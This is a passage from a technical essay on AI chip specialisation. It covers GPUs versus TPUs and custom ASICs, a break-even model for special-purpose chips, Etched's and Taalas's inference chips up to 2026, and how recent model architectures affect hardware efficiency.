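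The last factor requires models with a fixed pattern of zeros, which few developers prepare, and without it the gain is 500-fold. Like Google's 3,600, this figure compares peak rates in different number formats, and the newer chip draws about three times as much power. The breakdown is still useful, though. Short numbers and matrix instructions, which Google's engineers built the first TPU around, account for a factor of 200, while better transistors contributed a factor of 2.5. By Nvidia's own account, most of its progress came from specialising the GPU for neural networks.

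### Leaving CUDA

Rival chips could often match Nvidia's in arithmetic, but their buyers could not get equivalent software and support. Nvidia's customers had libraries such as cuDNN, tools for finding errors and slow spots, and a large supply of engineers who knew CUDA. Outsiders also wrote fast code for Nvidia's chips first. For example, FlashAttention, which Stanford researchers published in 2022, computes attention in blocks small enough for a GPU's on-chip memory. Emani and colleagues simply switched it on for their A100 runs.

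Zhang and colleagues ran into compiler problems on Gaudi. One of the attention methods they tried includes two calculations that don't depend on each other, so the matrix engine and the programmable cores could have worked at the same time. Habana's compiler did not detect this, and the matrix engine sat idle. A layer that used a gated linear unit, which multiplies one set of values by another, ran about 9% slower than layers with simpler functions. The researchers attributed this to poor software support. Llama models use a close relative of this function. The researchers advised users to write programs with PyTorch's most basic operations and avoid shorthand such as *torch.einsum*, because otherwise the compiler could not divide the work well. Anyone who needed a new operation on the programmable cores had to write it in Habana's own dialect of C.

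None of these faults is large, but together they take up engineers' time. The researchers who found them worked at universities and a national laboratory. At Argonne, Emani and colleagues left three of their six systems out of a test on longer texts because the software support was limited or the work was unfinished. They chose GPT-2 XL, which was already four years old, partly because it was easy to get running on all the systems.

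The barrier was lower for a company with a few large programs. Google's developers had moved their programs to the first TPU with fairly little new code, and a cloud company can spread that effort over thousands of chips. A laboratory or bank with many small, changing models would have had to repeat the work for each one, while its old code ran faster on the next Nvidia GPU with no changes. This helps to explain why Google and Amazon kept making their own chips while start-ups that sold to all kinds of customers struggled.

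### Is a GPU still a general-purpose chip?

The H100 is still general enough to run any CUDA program, including weather and physics simulations in 64-bit arithmetic, which TPUs are not built for. But its ordinary cores peak at 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, about 3% of what its matrix units reach in FP8, so a program that can't use the matrix units leaves most of the advertised speed unused. The chip also has little graphics capability left, since only two of its 66 processor clusters can draw images.

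The rival chips were more flexible than the word "ASIC" suggests. Gaudi2 has 24 programmable cores, and the IPU handled branching programs better than GPUs did. Xu and colleagues place GPUs with matrix units on the same spectrum as TPUs and ASICs. By 2023, GPUs and their rivals differed technically only in degree. In Google's own tests, TPU v4 did about 2.2 times as much work per watt as the A100, far less than the 50-fold gap Hameed and colleagues measured in 2011 between parallel processors and an ASIC.

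Nvidia has since gone beyond adapting the GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the company presented an inference chip based on Groq's design, with racks already in production. The timing of Volta doesn't fit well with the idea that hardware specialises once architectures settle. Nvidia designed Volta's matrix units when its customers mainly ran convolutional networks, and released them in 2017, the year of the transformer paper. This was safe because matrix multiplication was an established operation long before any particular model design had settled.

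## 2022 to 2026: chips built for one architecture or one model

TPUs and Nvidia's matrix units speed up matrix multiplication, which almost every neural network uses. Two start-ups have tried to build more specialised chips. Etched, in California, set out in 2022 to build a chip that runs only transformers. Taalas, in Toronto, has built one that runs a single language model, with the weights fixed in the silicon. Both companies relied on the argument that once a calculation stops changing, a company can afford to build circuits for it alone, and a flexible chip then has difficulty matching their performance.

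### Bitcoin mining and video decoding

*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) says that people generally adopt specialised designs when the gain outweighs the cost of specialising. For example, computer scientists have shown that programs run faster on an operating system without general-purpose layers, but nobody has rewritten Linux that way.

Bitcoin mining passes this test easily. Miners compete to find a number for which a fixed function gives a suitable result, and those whose machines cost the least per attempt earn the most. They moved from CPUs to GPUs and then to ASICs. According to Etched, once mining ASICs reached the market in 2014, it was cheaper to throw GPUs away than to mine with them.

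Video decoding is the other usual example. Phones decode video on dedicated circuits because a general-purpose processor can use hundreds of times as much energy for this kind of work. *Arch2030* (2016), a report on the future of computer architecture, noted that specialised designs had succeeded commercially only in enormous markets such as video games and mobile video playback.

In both cases, rules set outside the chip keep the calculation fixed. Every Bitcoin participant's software enforces the same function, and a phone must follow a video's published format to play it. If the rules change, the chips can lose most of their use, as happened to the ASICs built for Ethereum, another large cryptocurrency, when it gave up mining in September 2022. No standard requires AI developers to keep using transformers. They use them because transformers work well and suit the existing hardware and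 software.

### Thompson and Spanuth's model

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) explains why specialised chips were rare for decades and then became common. CPU sales paid for better CPUs, which brought more sales. CPU performance per dollar rose 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, so a specialised chip soon fell behind the next CPUs. Hooker adds that the few attempts to build specialised supercomputers for research in that era were short-lived and lost money. From 2008 to 2013 the improvement slowed to 8% a year, so a specialised chip could keep its lead for longer.

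They compare this with electric motors. In 1917 a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income. The Hamilton-Beach Company therefore sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could drive several appliances. But motors improved too slowly for one cheap design to suit both a small fan and a blender, and manufacturers went back to building a different motor into each appliance.

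In their model, a buyer chooses between one specialised chip and a series of universal chips that cost the same in total, each replaced after four years by a better one. The specialised chip wins if it does more work over the whole period. The speed-up it needs is

speed-up = ((1 + λ)ᵀ − 1) ÷ (T × ln(1 + λ))

where λ is the yearly improvement of universal chips and T is the number of years for which the series lasts. T grows with the price of the specialised chip, which depends on how many units share the design cost. Thompson and Spanuth put the design cost at $30 million and the manufacturing cost at $50 per chip, and got these break-even volumes:

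| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed, universal chips improving 48% a year | Chips needed, universal chips improving 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100× | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10× | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2× | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

Rewriting software raises the thresholds. At an estimated $11 per line, rewriting a 100,000-line program adds about $1 million to the design cost, and rewriting Microsoft Office, with some 45 million lines, would add about $500 million.

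The direction of the result is convincing, but the volumes in the right-hand column rest on the odd assumption that the buyer uses one processor at a time, as a PC owner does. At 81,000 units the specialised chip costs $420 to design and make, against $100 for a universal one, so the buyer has to keep it for almost 17 years to break even. At 15,000 units, breaking even takes 82 years. But a data centre can spread a job over as many chips as it likes, so it only has to compare what the same work costs on each kind of chip.

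The model also treats GPUs as specialised chips, because in 2018 the universal alternative was the CPU. For Etched and Taalas, the universal alternative is the GPU, which has improved much faster than CPUs did after 2008.

Thompson and Spanuth list four properties that make a calculation suitable for specialised chips: it can run in parallel, it is stable and arrives at regular intervals, it needs few memory accesses, and it tolerates low precision. Bitcoin mining has all four. Language-model inference can run in parallel and tolerates low precision, and it may be stable and regular enough, but it needs many memory accesses because decode reads the whole model from memory for every pass. Etched and Taalas dealt with this problem in different ways.

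### When a special chip pays

For a data centre, the condition is short. Let S be what a company would spend on GPUs to do a certain kind of work over the chip's life, including electricity. Let s be the advantage of the special chip, so that the same work costs S/s on it. Let F be the one-off cost of designing the chip and its software. The chip pays if

S(1 − 1/s) > F

The left side is the saving. If, for example, F is $500 million and s is 1.5, the chip saves a third of the GPU bill, so S has to exceed $1.5 billion.

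| Advantage s | GPU spending needed to recover $500 million |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | $5.5 billion |
| 1.5 | $1.5 billion |
| 2 | $1.0 billion |
| 3 | $750 million |
| 20 | $526 million |

Beyond about a threefold advantage, more speed hardly lowers the threshold, because a company can't save more than its whole GPU bill. A company with a $300 million bill can't recover $500 million however good the chip is. Specialised chips therefore need a large market first.

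The design cost is the least certain of these numbers. Etched wrote in 2024 that chip projects cost $50 million to $100 million, and that a 1% improvement would justify one for a model with an inference bill of $10 billion. That improvement would save $100 million, enough to cover Etched's estimate, but if F is $500 million the improvement would have to be about 5%. The advantage s also reflects both better design and lower price. A cloud company that makes its own chips avoids Nvidia's profit margin, so its s can be above 1 even if its design is no better than a GPU.

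GPUs also improve while engineers are designing the special chip. Suppose the chip is planned to do 3 times as much work per dollar as the GPUs on sale at the start, it takes two and a half years to reach the data centre, and GPUs do 1.4 times as much work per dollar each year. By then GPUs have improved 1.4^2.5 = 2.32-fold, so the chip's advantage has shrunk to 3 ÷ 2.32, or about 1.3, and the spending needed has risen from $750 million to $2.2 billion. A planned advantage of 1.5 would have become a disadvantage. Even with a planned advantage of 3, new GPUs would catch up after the chip had been in service for about nine months, so its owner would have little reason to order more.

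The rate of 1.4 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At the 8% a year that Thompson and Spanuth give for CPUs after 2008, the chip would still have an advantage of about 2.5 when it arrived. Etched argued in 2024 that GPUs had "gotten bigger" without getting better, with arithmetic per unit of chip area nearly flat for four years. If so, a rival chip would lose little of its advantage during development. But shorter number formats, faster memory or better software can let a GPU do more work per dollar even if its arithmetic per unit of area stays flat.

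Finally, the architecture may change. Let p be the probability that it does, and that the chip is then useless. If the company finds out after paying for the design but before ordering chips, it loses F and the expected saving falls to (1 − p) × S(1 − 1/s). If it finds out only after buying all the chips, it loses their cost as well and still has to pay for GPUs. The condition then becomes

S(1 − p − 1/s) > F

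If the advantage after the delay is 1.294 and the chance of a change, p, is 20%, the chip needs to replace about $2.8 billion of GPU spending to pay off in the first case and about $18 billion in the second. Once p passes 23%, the second case cannot pay off at any scale, because the expected loss on useless chips exceeds the saving on useful ones. A planned advantage of 20 is far safer, since it would still be 8.6 after the same delay and the chip could pay off with p as high as 88%.

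So the better a chip is than a GPU, the less settled the architecture needs to be. The condition also explains why designers hedge by adding programmable units, which lower s a little but can lower p a great deal.

### Etched's transformer chip

Three Harvard dropouts, Gavin Uberti, Robert Wachen and Chris Zhu, started Etched in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. In 2024 the company announced Sohu, which it called the first chip built specially for transformers. Etched said a server with eight Sohu chips would process over 500,000 tokens per second on Llama 70B and replace 160 H100 GPUs. It acknowledged that Sohu could not run the recommendation models behind Instagram's advertisements, the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2, or convolutional and recurrent networks. The chip would also be useless if transformers gave way to state-space models, and Uberti had told Bloomberg that in that case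 "we'll be hosed". State-space models carry a fixed-size summary of the text forward instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, as transformers do.

The speed was a projection for 8-bit arithmetic, with prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 128. The 500,000 tokens per second must include the prompts, which means a server would write about 29,000 answer tokens per second. Llama 70B takes about 140 billion operations per token, so if all 500,000 were answer tokens, the server would also have to read 16 prompt tokens for each one, and every chip would have to run at 75 times the H100's peak rate.

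On that reading each Sohu chip had to sustain about 8,750 trillion operations per second. Etched said it would keep over 90% of its arithmetic units busy, so its peak would have been about 9,700 trillion, five times that of the H100. The other factor of four in the claimed 20-fold advantage came from keeping the units busier. (Etched put GPU utilisation at about 30%. Its own comparison implies 22%.)

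Etched explained the extra arithmetic by counting transistors. A multiply-add circuit takes about 10,000 of them. The H100 has 528 matrix units with 512 such circuits each, which comes to 2.7 billion transistors out of 80 billion, or about 3.3%. Etched concluded that a chip without the circuits for running other programs could fit far more arithmetic. But the other 97% includes on-chip memory, links and memory connections, which a transformer chip also needs. XPU.pub's *Etched Sohu Commits Transformers to Silicon* noted that the count probably leaves out spare circuits that manufacturers add to raise the share of working chips, though it accepted that a denser design was possible.

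Power was a harder limit than chip area. If Sohu drew a kilowatt, about what XPU.pub estimates for Google's Ironwood, it could use only about 0.1 picojoules per operation at its peak rate, half of what Ironwood uses. Removing control logic saves some energy, but Google had already removed much of that logic from Ironwood. Etched did not explain in its 2024 announcement how it would halve the remaining energy per operation.

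Etched did address memory, the usual bottleneck in decode. Its answer was continuous batching, in which software fills each pass through the model with tokens at different stages. One pass might hold the 2,048 prompt tokens of one request and the next answer token for each of 127 others. In 16-bit numbers that pass takes about 304 trillion operations and reads about 212 gigabytes, of which 140 are weights and 72 stored attention data, so each byte serves about 1,400 operations. Nvidia's H200 would need 6,800 trillion operations per second to use all its memory bandwidth on such work, and it peaks at 989 trillion. Arithmetic is therefore the limit, and a chip with more of it would go faster. (Etched counted 64 layers where Llama 3 70B has 80, but correcting this changes the result by less than a tenth.)

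The argument is sound for that mix of 16 tokens read for each one written. If prompts and answers were equally long, a pass with 127 users would hold 254 tokens instead of 2,175. The H200's memory could then feed only about 800 trillion operations per second, less than the chip's peak, so extra multipliers would stand idle. Etched argued that most products have much longer prompts than answers. That was true of chatbots in 2024, but models that reason at length before answering write far more.

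Etched argued that the architecture had settled because GPT-2 and Llama 3, released five years apart, have nearly identical designs apart from scale. It also argued that once transformer chips were on sale, a new architecture would have to run faster on GPUs than transformers ran on Sohu to compete. Hooker had warned about this feedback and described the hardware lottery as a problem for research, while Etched treated it as protection for its business. The feedback would only take effect if customers first bought a great many Sohus.

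XPU.pub thought a 20-fold gain was feasible but considered such a narrow design risky, since even a small change to the model, such as a very different activation function, could make a fixed circuit inefficient. It gave the example of a networking chip with a circuit built to extract five parameters from each data packet. After the chip was finished, the customer asked for seven, which made the circuit useless. XPU.pub also expected large companies to copy the idea if it worked.

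### Etched in 2026

Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026), published on 30 June, described a different product, sold as whole racks for inference. The company now had more than 400 engineers, working chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and over $1 billion in customer contracts. The announcement did not mention Sohu or transformers, gave no tokens-per-second figure, and based its case on two technologies.

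One is low-voltage arithmetic, which addresses the power limit that the 2024 plan had left unsolved. Etched says that many chips slow their clocks to avoid overheating and often sustain less than half their peak rate in inference. Its own arithmetic units run at under half the usual voltage. Hamid (2026), a partner at Kleiner Perkins, which has invested in the company, explains in *Etched* that the power spent on switching transistors rises roughly with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts that power to about a quarter. Transistors also switch more slowly at low voltage, so designers use more of them to compensate. For example, a multiplier at half the voltage and half the clock speed draws an eighth of the power, and two such multipliers match the original's throughput with a quarter of its power. Etched claims that this lets its chips run very large mixture-of-experts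 models at over 80% of their peak rate.

The other is shared memory. Each chip combines HBM with on-chip SRAM, and a fast network lets chips in a group read one another's memory as a single pool. The aim is to give each user tokens nearly as quickly as SRAM-only chips do, but with more memory capacity. *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some communication tasks take 700 milliseconds on this network and 4,000 on rivals. The unit should probably be nanoseconds, since a chip that waited 700 milliseconds for data could not serve a language model, but the ratio would be nearly sixfold either way.

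Neither technology depends on the transformer. Low voltage reduces the energy needed for any large matrix product, and pooled memory helps any model that is too big for one chip. The remaining specialisation is for inference in general. Leaving out the circuits needed for training frees power or space for more inference work (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Investors and the press have since described Etched's chips as running a wider range of models. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Etched* lists sparse mixture-of-experts models, dense transformers and "alternative architectures entirely, like Mamba", a state-space model of the kind that was supposed to make the chips useless. A company press release in August, reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $700 Million at a $21 Billion Valuation* (2026), mentions "non-transformer designs" already running. Hamid writes that the original thesis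 "expanded to inference more broadly", and Deutscher calls the change a pivot.

Etched therefore appears to have widened its design before it sold a single chip, though it has not said so, and the 2024 announcement may have exaggerated how rigid the first design was. Being able to run Mamba also doesn't mean running it fast, and nobody has published a speed. Still, the change is in the direction that the break-even condition suggests. Most of Etched's planned advantage came from packing in many arithmetic units and keeping them busy, and it could still do that while adding enough flexibility to reduce the risk from a change in model architecture.

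Etched shipped its first rack in July 2026 to Jane Street, a trading firm, which said it was pleased with early results and the chip's precision but gave no figures. Jane Street also led the $700 million funding round that valued Etched at $21 billion, so it has an interest in the company's success. Sequoia writes that the system beat its rivals on standard curves of throughput against interactivity, but publishes no curves. In June, Converge Digest (2026) observed that the performance claims rested on internal customer testing. No independent benchmark seems to have appeared by early December 2026, two and a half years after the first announcement.

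Etched has probably lost some of its lead because of the delay. In 2024 it claimed its chip was 20 times as fast as the H100 and 10 times as fast as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, so by its own estimates one GPU generation would halve the advantage. Nvidia has since moved on to another, Rubin. Etched's funding also shows that a full system costs far more than the $50–100 million it once gave as the cost of a chip project. It had raised at least $1.8 billion by August. Etched hasn't spent all of that money, and some of it will pay for production, but its $1 billion in contracts is revenue, and it must first use that to pay for making the racks.

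### Taalas's single-model chip

In February 2026 Taalas released HC1, a chip that runs only the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. Taalas's founders, Ljubisa Bajic and Drago Ignjatovic, had earlier founded the chip company Tenstorrent. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic gives HC1's speed as 17,000 tokens per second for one user.

HC1 is fast because it stores the weights in read-only memory, written during manufacture, and multiplies by them in place instead of fetching them. A conventional chip would have to read all 8 billion weights, which take up 3 gigabytes at three bits each, for every token. Producing 17,000 tokens per second for one user would need 51,000 gigabytes per second, seven times the bandwidth of Ironwood's HBM. Bajic told The Next Platform (2026) that a single transistor stores four bits and does the associated multiplication, but he would not say how.

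The chip's transistor count makes that density plausible. HC1 has 53 billion transistors in total, or between six and seven per weight. Ordinary SRAM takes six transistors to store one bit, so storing the model in SRAM at three bits per weight would take about 144 billion, not counting the transistors needed for arithmetic. HC1 uses some SRAM for stored attention data and any small adjustments to the model.

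heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* compares the speeds that different systems give one user on the same model:

| System | Tokens/s per user, Llama 3.1 8B | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | 17,000 | Taalas |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis, an independent tester |
| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis |
| Nvidia H200 | 230 | Nvidia |

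Taalas put a chatbot online, so outsiders could roughly check the HC1 figure. heise online reached almost 16,000 tokens per second. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* reports 15,000 to 16,000 on typical questions, and the outline of a 14-chapter book in 0.064 seconds, though it took its rates from the chatbot's own display. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, wanted to include a video but found the demo so fast that it would have looked like a screenshot. None of the three doubted that the chatbot was extremely fast.

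The cost figures are much weaker. Taalas says HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as rival systems and uses a tenth of the power, but it does not show how it calculated either figure. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives about $0.0075 per million tokens, against the $0.10 that Cerebras charges. This 13-fold gap is not a like-for-like comparison, because the first figure seems to be an estimated cost and the second is a retail price. Speed for one user is also a poor guide to cost, since a GPU serves many users at once.

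Bajic concedes that the model also gives somewhat worse answers on HC1, which mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights, than on a GPU. He says that short number formats were not yet standardised when the design began, and that the next generation, HC2, will use a standard 4-bit format. The model was released in July 2024, 19 months before the chip appeared.

Users can still set the context length and add low-rank adapters. These adapters are a common method of fine-tuning that leaves the weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million fixed ones. That is enough to teach a model a style or a narrow task, but not to make an old model match a new one.

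Taalas tries to limit obsolescence by designing chips quickly and cheaply. Bajic says that a team of 24 spent $30 million on the first product and that the company can turn a new model into silicon in two months. If GPUs improve 1.4-fold a year, a chip loses about 6% of its advantage in two months and more than half during a normal design cycle. With F at $30 million and an assumed tenfold advantage, the chip saves money once the GPU bill for that one model exceeds about $33 million. The two months apply only to putting a new model on an existing platform. The platform itself takes much longer to develop, as Willison inferred from the 3-bit format.

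A model's weights may then change before the chip has earned back its cost. Google released a new version of one of its recommendation models about every six weeks, which is faster than Taalas can make a chip. The method would better suit a model that a company uses unchanged for a year or more, such as one in a translation service.

Large models are a further problem because they need many chips. HC1 holds 8 billion weights and Bajic expects up to 20 billion per chip in the next generation, so DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion, would need about 34 chips. He speaks of "few tens of chips" even for models with trillions of weights, but at 20 billion per chip, one trillion weights would take 50. Each chip would hold different weights, so the factory would need different masks, the stencils that pattern the silicon, for at least the layers that store them. The design cost would therefore rise with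 the size of the model, and HC1's cost is low because its model is small. The Kaitchup reports a simulation of DeepSeek R1 at about 12,000 tokens per second per user and 7.6 cents per million tokens, but nobody has built that system. Taalas planned to deploy a leading-edge model on HC2 in the winter of 2026.

On 6 August 2026 AMD (2026), Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, announced an agreement to buy Taalas. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms, and calls HC1 a test chip. AMD plans to sell the technology in systems alongside its Instinct GPUs. Customers could put a stable, heavily used model on fixed silicon and run everything else on the GPUs, which would limit their loss when the fixed model goes out of date. Taalas has shown that a chip can hold one small model and run it about nine times as fast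 for each user as the best programmable alternative in heise online's comparison. It has not yet shown that customers will spend enough on one frozen model to pay for the chip.

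## 2017 to 2026: how far model architectures have settled

In 2024, Etched compared GPT-2 with Llama 3 to argue that the transformer had settled. Later models are a harder test of that claim. Most of the detailed reports on them come from Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the designs of their strongest models secret. Google reports that transformers make up 74% of the work on its training chips, but that figure includes every variation on the transformer.

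Four features of model architectures have lasted since 2017. Matrix multiplication accounts for nearly all of the arithmetic. Some layers use attention to draw on earlier tokens. Each layer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, which carries information from the first layer to the last. Models generate one token at a time. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek states in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its V4 models keep the transformer architecture.

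The layers themselves have changed a lot. The table compares Llama 3 with three models from 2026. The Kimi K3 figures come from codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, which explains Moonshot AI's technical report on the model. The Qwen figures come from the Alibaba Qwen team's report, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026).

| Model | Weights | Weights used per token | How it looks back at earlier tokens |
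|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 70 billion | Full attention in all 80 layers |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Two kinds of compressed attention, in alternate layers |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 69 recurrent layers and 24 with full attention |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | 6 billion | Three recurrent layers for every one with sparse attention |

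### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large matrix product with many small ones of uneven size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's router picks six of 384 experts for each token, and Kimi K3's picks 16 of 896. If tokens spread evenly over DeepSeek's experts, each expert processes one token in 64. Ironwood needs about 316 tokens per pass to stay busy with a dense model at one byte per weight, so it would need about 20,000 in DeepSeek's expert layers.

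Operators do this by spreading the experts over many chips. Each chip then collects the tokens meant for its experts from all the others. With 64 chips, the 20,000 tokens again come to about 316 per chip. Kimi (2026) recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators with fast links between them. Memory capacity alone would not require that many, since seven or eight Ironwood chips could hold the model at 4 bits per weight.

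DeepSeek calculated how fast the links between chips must be. To use an expert on another chip, a chip sends 7,168 one-byte numbers for each token and gets back 7,168 two-byte numbers, or 21,504 bytes in total. The expert applies three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072 weights, which takes 132 million operations, or 6,144 for each byte transferred. If a chip's operations per second are less than 6,144 times its link speed in bytes per second, software can compute and send at the same time so that the traffic adds no delay.

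An H100 does 1,979 trillion FP8 operations per second and has links of 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, or about 4,400 operations per byte, so its links are fast enough. Ironwood's six links together carry 600 gigabytes per second, which gives about 7,700 operations per byte. Its links would therefore limit its speed above 80% of peak, and sooner if messages had to pass through other chips. In tests on Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, DeepSeek's software for overlapping computation and communication ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as software that kept them separate.

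### Compressed attention

Patel and Singh see the history of attention as a series of hardware-driven changes, each of which shrinks the KV cache. A layer runs many copies of attention, called heads, in parallel. GPT-3 stores separate keys and values for every head, which takes 19.3 gigabytes for 4,096 tokens. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3 shares keys and values among groups of heads and needs 1.3 gigabytes. DeepSeek's earlier models went further with latent attention, which stores one short list of numbers per token for all the heads.

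DeepSeek-V4 also shortens the list of tokens it attends to. One kind of layer merges the entries of every four tokens into one, scores the merged entries in FP4 arithmetic to save compute, and attends only to the 1,024 highest-scoring ones. The other kind merges the entries of every 128 tokens and attends to all the merged entries. Both kinds also attend to the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro's KV cache is a tenth the size of its predecessor's.

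In exchange for the saving, the computation becomes less regular. For each new token, the chip has to find the 1,024 highest of 250,000 scores, then fetch about 0.6 kilobytes from each of 1,024 scattered places in memory. Large matrix units don't help with either step. The caches also differ in size from layer to layer, and DeepSeek had to replace the standard method of managing them.

Merging also complicates speculative decoding, a common way to speed up decode. A small model guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in one pass, so one read of the weights can produce several tokens. Software can normally delete the cache entries for wrong guesses, but in DeepSeek-V4 a wrong guess can spoil an entry that also covers correct tokens. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) is an attempt to rework the method for these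 caches.

DeepSeek has changed the design again. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published about three months after the V4 report, describes a 40-layer model split into an encoder and a decoder. All but two of the layers use a second version of compressed attention.

### Recurrent layers

Recurrent networks have almost vanished from Google's training chips, but recurrence has returned inside models that count as transformers. Gated DeltaNet, which researchers published in 2024, replaces the growing list of keys and values with one fixed-size matrix S per head. For each token, the layer computes an error e and then updates S:

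e = v − αSᵀk

S ← αS + βkeᵀ

Here k and v are the token's key and value. Both α and β are between 0 and 1; α fades the old contents, and β sets how strongly to write. The error is the gap between the new value and what the matrix already returns for that key. Suppose the matrix returns 5 for a key, the new value is 8, nothing fades and β is 0.5. The matrix then returns 6.5. Simpler kinds of linear attention would add the two values and return 13, so the old and new values would be mixed together. Kimi K3 uses a variant that gives each of the 128 rows of S its own rate of fading.

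By codepointer's figures, K3's recurrent layers use about 222 mebibytes per request, regardless of text length. With a million tokens of context, the whole model needs about 29 gigabytes for one user, compared with 112 if all 93 layers used latent attention. For texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens, the recurrent design uses more memory than latent attention would.

Recurrence also puts a different load on a chip. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI chips, estimates in *Kimi K3* (2026) that updating a state takes seven operations and moves eight bytes for each number in it. That is less than one operation per byte, whereas Ironwood needs 632 operations per byte to reach its peak. Serving more users doesn't raise the ratio, because each has a separate state. By this estimate, K3's recurrent layers move about 870 megabytes for every token they produce. The latent attention they replaced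 would read about 79 kilobytes for each token of context, so recurrence reduces memory traffic only when the context is longer than about 11,000 tokens. At a million tokens, it cuts the traffic almost 100-fold.

In prefill, the problem is instead that updating a state one token at a time never produces a product of two matrices, the only operation a GPU's matrix units perform. Moonshot's software therefore processes tokens in blocks of 16, which cuts the sequential updates for a million-token prompt from a million to 62,500.

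These layers can improve benchmark scores as well as lower computing costs. The Qwen team trained three small versions of one model with 25 billion weights, and the recurrent hybrid averaged 53.8% on nine benchmarks, against 49.9% for the version with full attention. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training problems, reports that three teams independently chose three recurrent layers for each attention layer. It also reports that the software for these layers crashed a training run and that speculative decoding brought little benefit.

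However, developers have not agreed on recurrence. According to SemiAnalysis, three other leading open models use sparse attention, with GLM 5.2 adopting a DeepSeek method and MiniMax M3 and MiMo V3 each using its own variant.

### Residual streams, activation functions and shorter numbers

All three of the 2026 models also alter the residual stream. DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next each widen it to four parallel streams, while K3 lets each layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier blocks. These changes mostly require a chip to store and send more intermediate results. DeepSeek reports that its change adds 6.7% to the time of a training stage, after substantial optimisation.

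Activation functions, the nonlinear steps between matrix products, also keep changing. DeepSeek-V4 uses SwiGLU, as Llama did, but DeepSeek has proposed replacing it with a function that needs no exponentials or divisions, because those operations can leave the matrix units idle. K3 instead added a hyperbolic tangent, which keeps the outputs within bounds. A circuit built only for SwiGLU would suit neither change, which is the risk XPU.pub saw in Etched's first design.

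Weights have shrunk to 4 bits. DeepSeek-V4 stores its experts in FP4, and K3 uses 4-bit weights with 8-bit intermediate results. On any chip that can unpack them, 4-bit weights need half the memory traffic of 8-bit weights. The arithmetic can get faster only on chips with FP4 circuits, which Ironwood lacks. DeepSeek says that even current chips with these circuits multiply FP4 by FP8 no faster than FP8 by FP8, though future chips could in theory do it a third more efficiently.

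### Text diffusion

DeepSeek, K3 and Qwen still generate text one token at a time. Text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps, would change hardware requirements more than any of the changes above. If a model refines 256 tokens in 32 passes, each read of the weights yields eight finished tokens per user instead of one, which relieves the memory bottleneck in decode. But the chip computes all 256 tokens in every pass, so it does 32 times as much arithmetic for each finished token. The extra arithmetic is worthwhile on a chip serving one user, because its multipliers are nearly idle anyway, but not on a chip that already serves hundreds.

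Jouppi and colleagues report that diffusion models now use more of Google's training chips than convolutional networks. They don't separate text from images and video, where diffusion is already common, so the figure is weak evidence about language models.

### Heads that don't fill the array

A chip can support every operation in a model and still run it inefficiently because the matrices are the wrong size. Attention multiplies a matrix of queries by a matrix of keys, and the dimension they share is the head width, the number of numbers in each query or key. Ironwood's arrays are 256 cells wide, so keys of 128 numbers fill only half the width. The compiler pads the rest with zeros, and the cells that hold them are still occupied in every cycle. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) use this arithmetic in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* to show that the array can reach at most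 50% of its capacity in these multiplications.

| Model | Head width | Most of a 256-wide array that attention products can use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 512 | 100% |
| DeepSeek's earlier latent attention | 192 | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128 | 50% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI's open model) | 64 | 25% |

Nvidia's matrix units work on much smaller blocks. Those in the V100 multiply 4-by-4 matrices, and head widths of 64, 128 and 192 are all multiples of four. Developers who train on GPUs can therefore use narrow heads, which reduce the computation needed for attention, and waste almost none of the matrix units' capacity. Google had narrowed the arrays in TPU v2 to avoid this kind of waste, but Ironwood's return to a width of 256 brought it back for attention. The waste may be worse in FP8, because Ironwood's arrays then take matrices of up to 512 by 512.

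The loss affects only some of the arithmetic, because the main matrices in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's experts are 7,168 by 3,072, both multiples of 256. If attention products made up a fifth of a model's arithmetic, a cap of 25% would make the whole calculation take 1.6 times as long, and a cap of 50% would make it take 1.2 times as long. Idle cells also matter less in decode, where memory usually limits speed.

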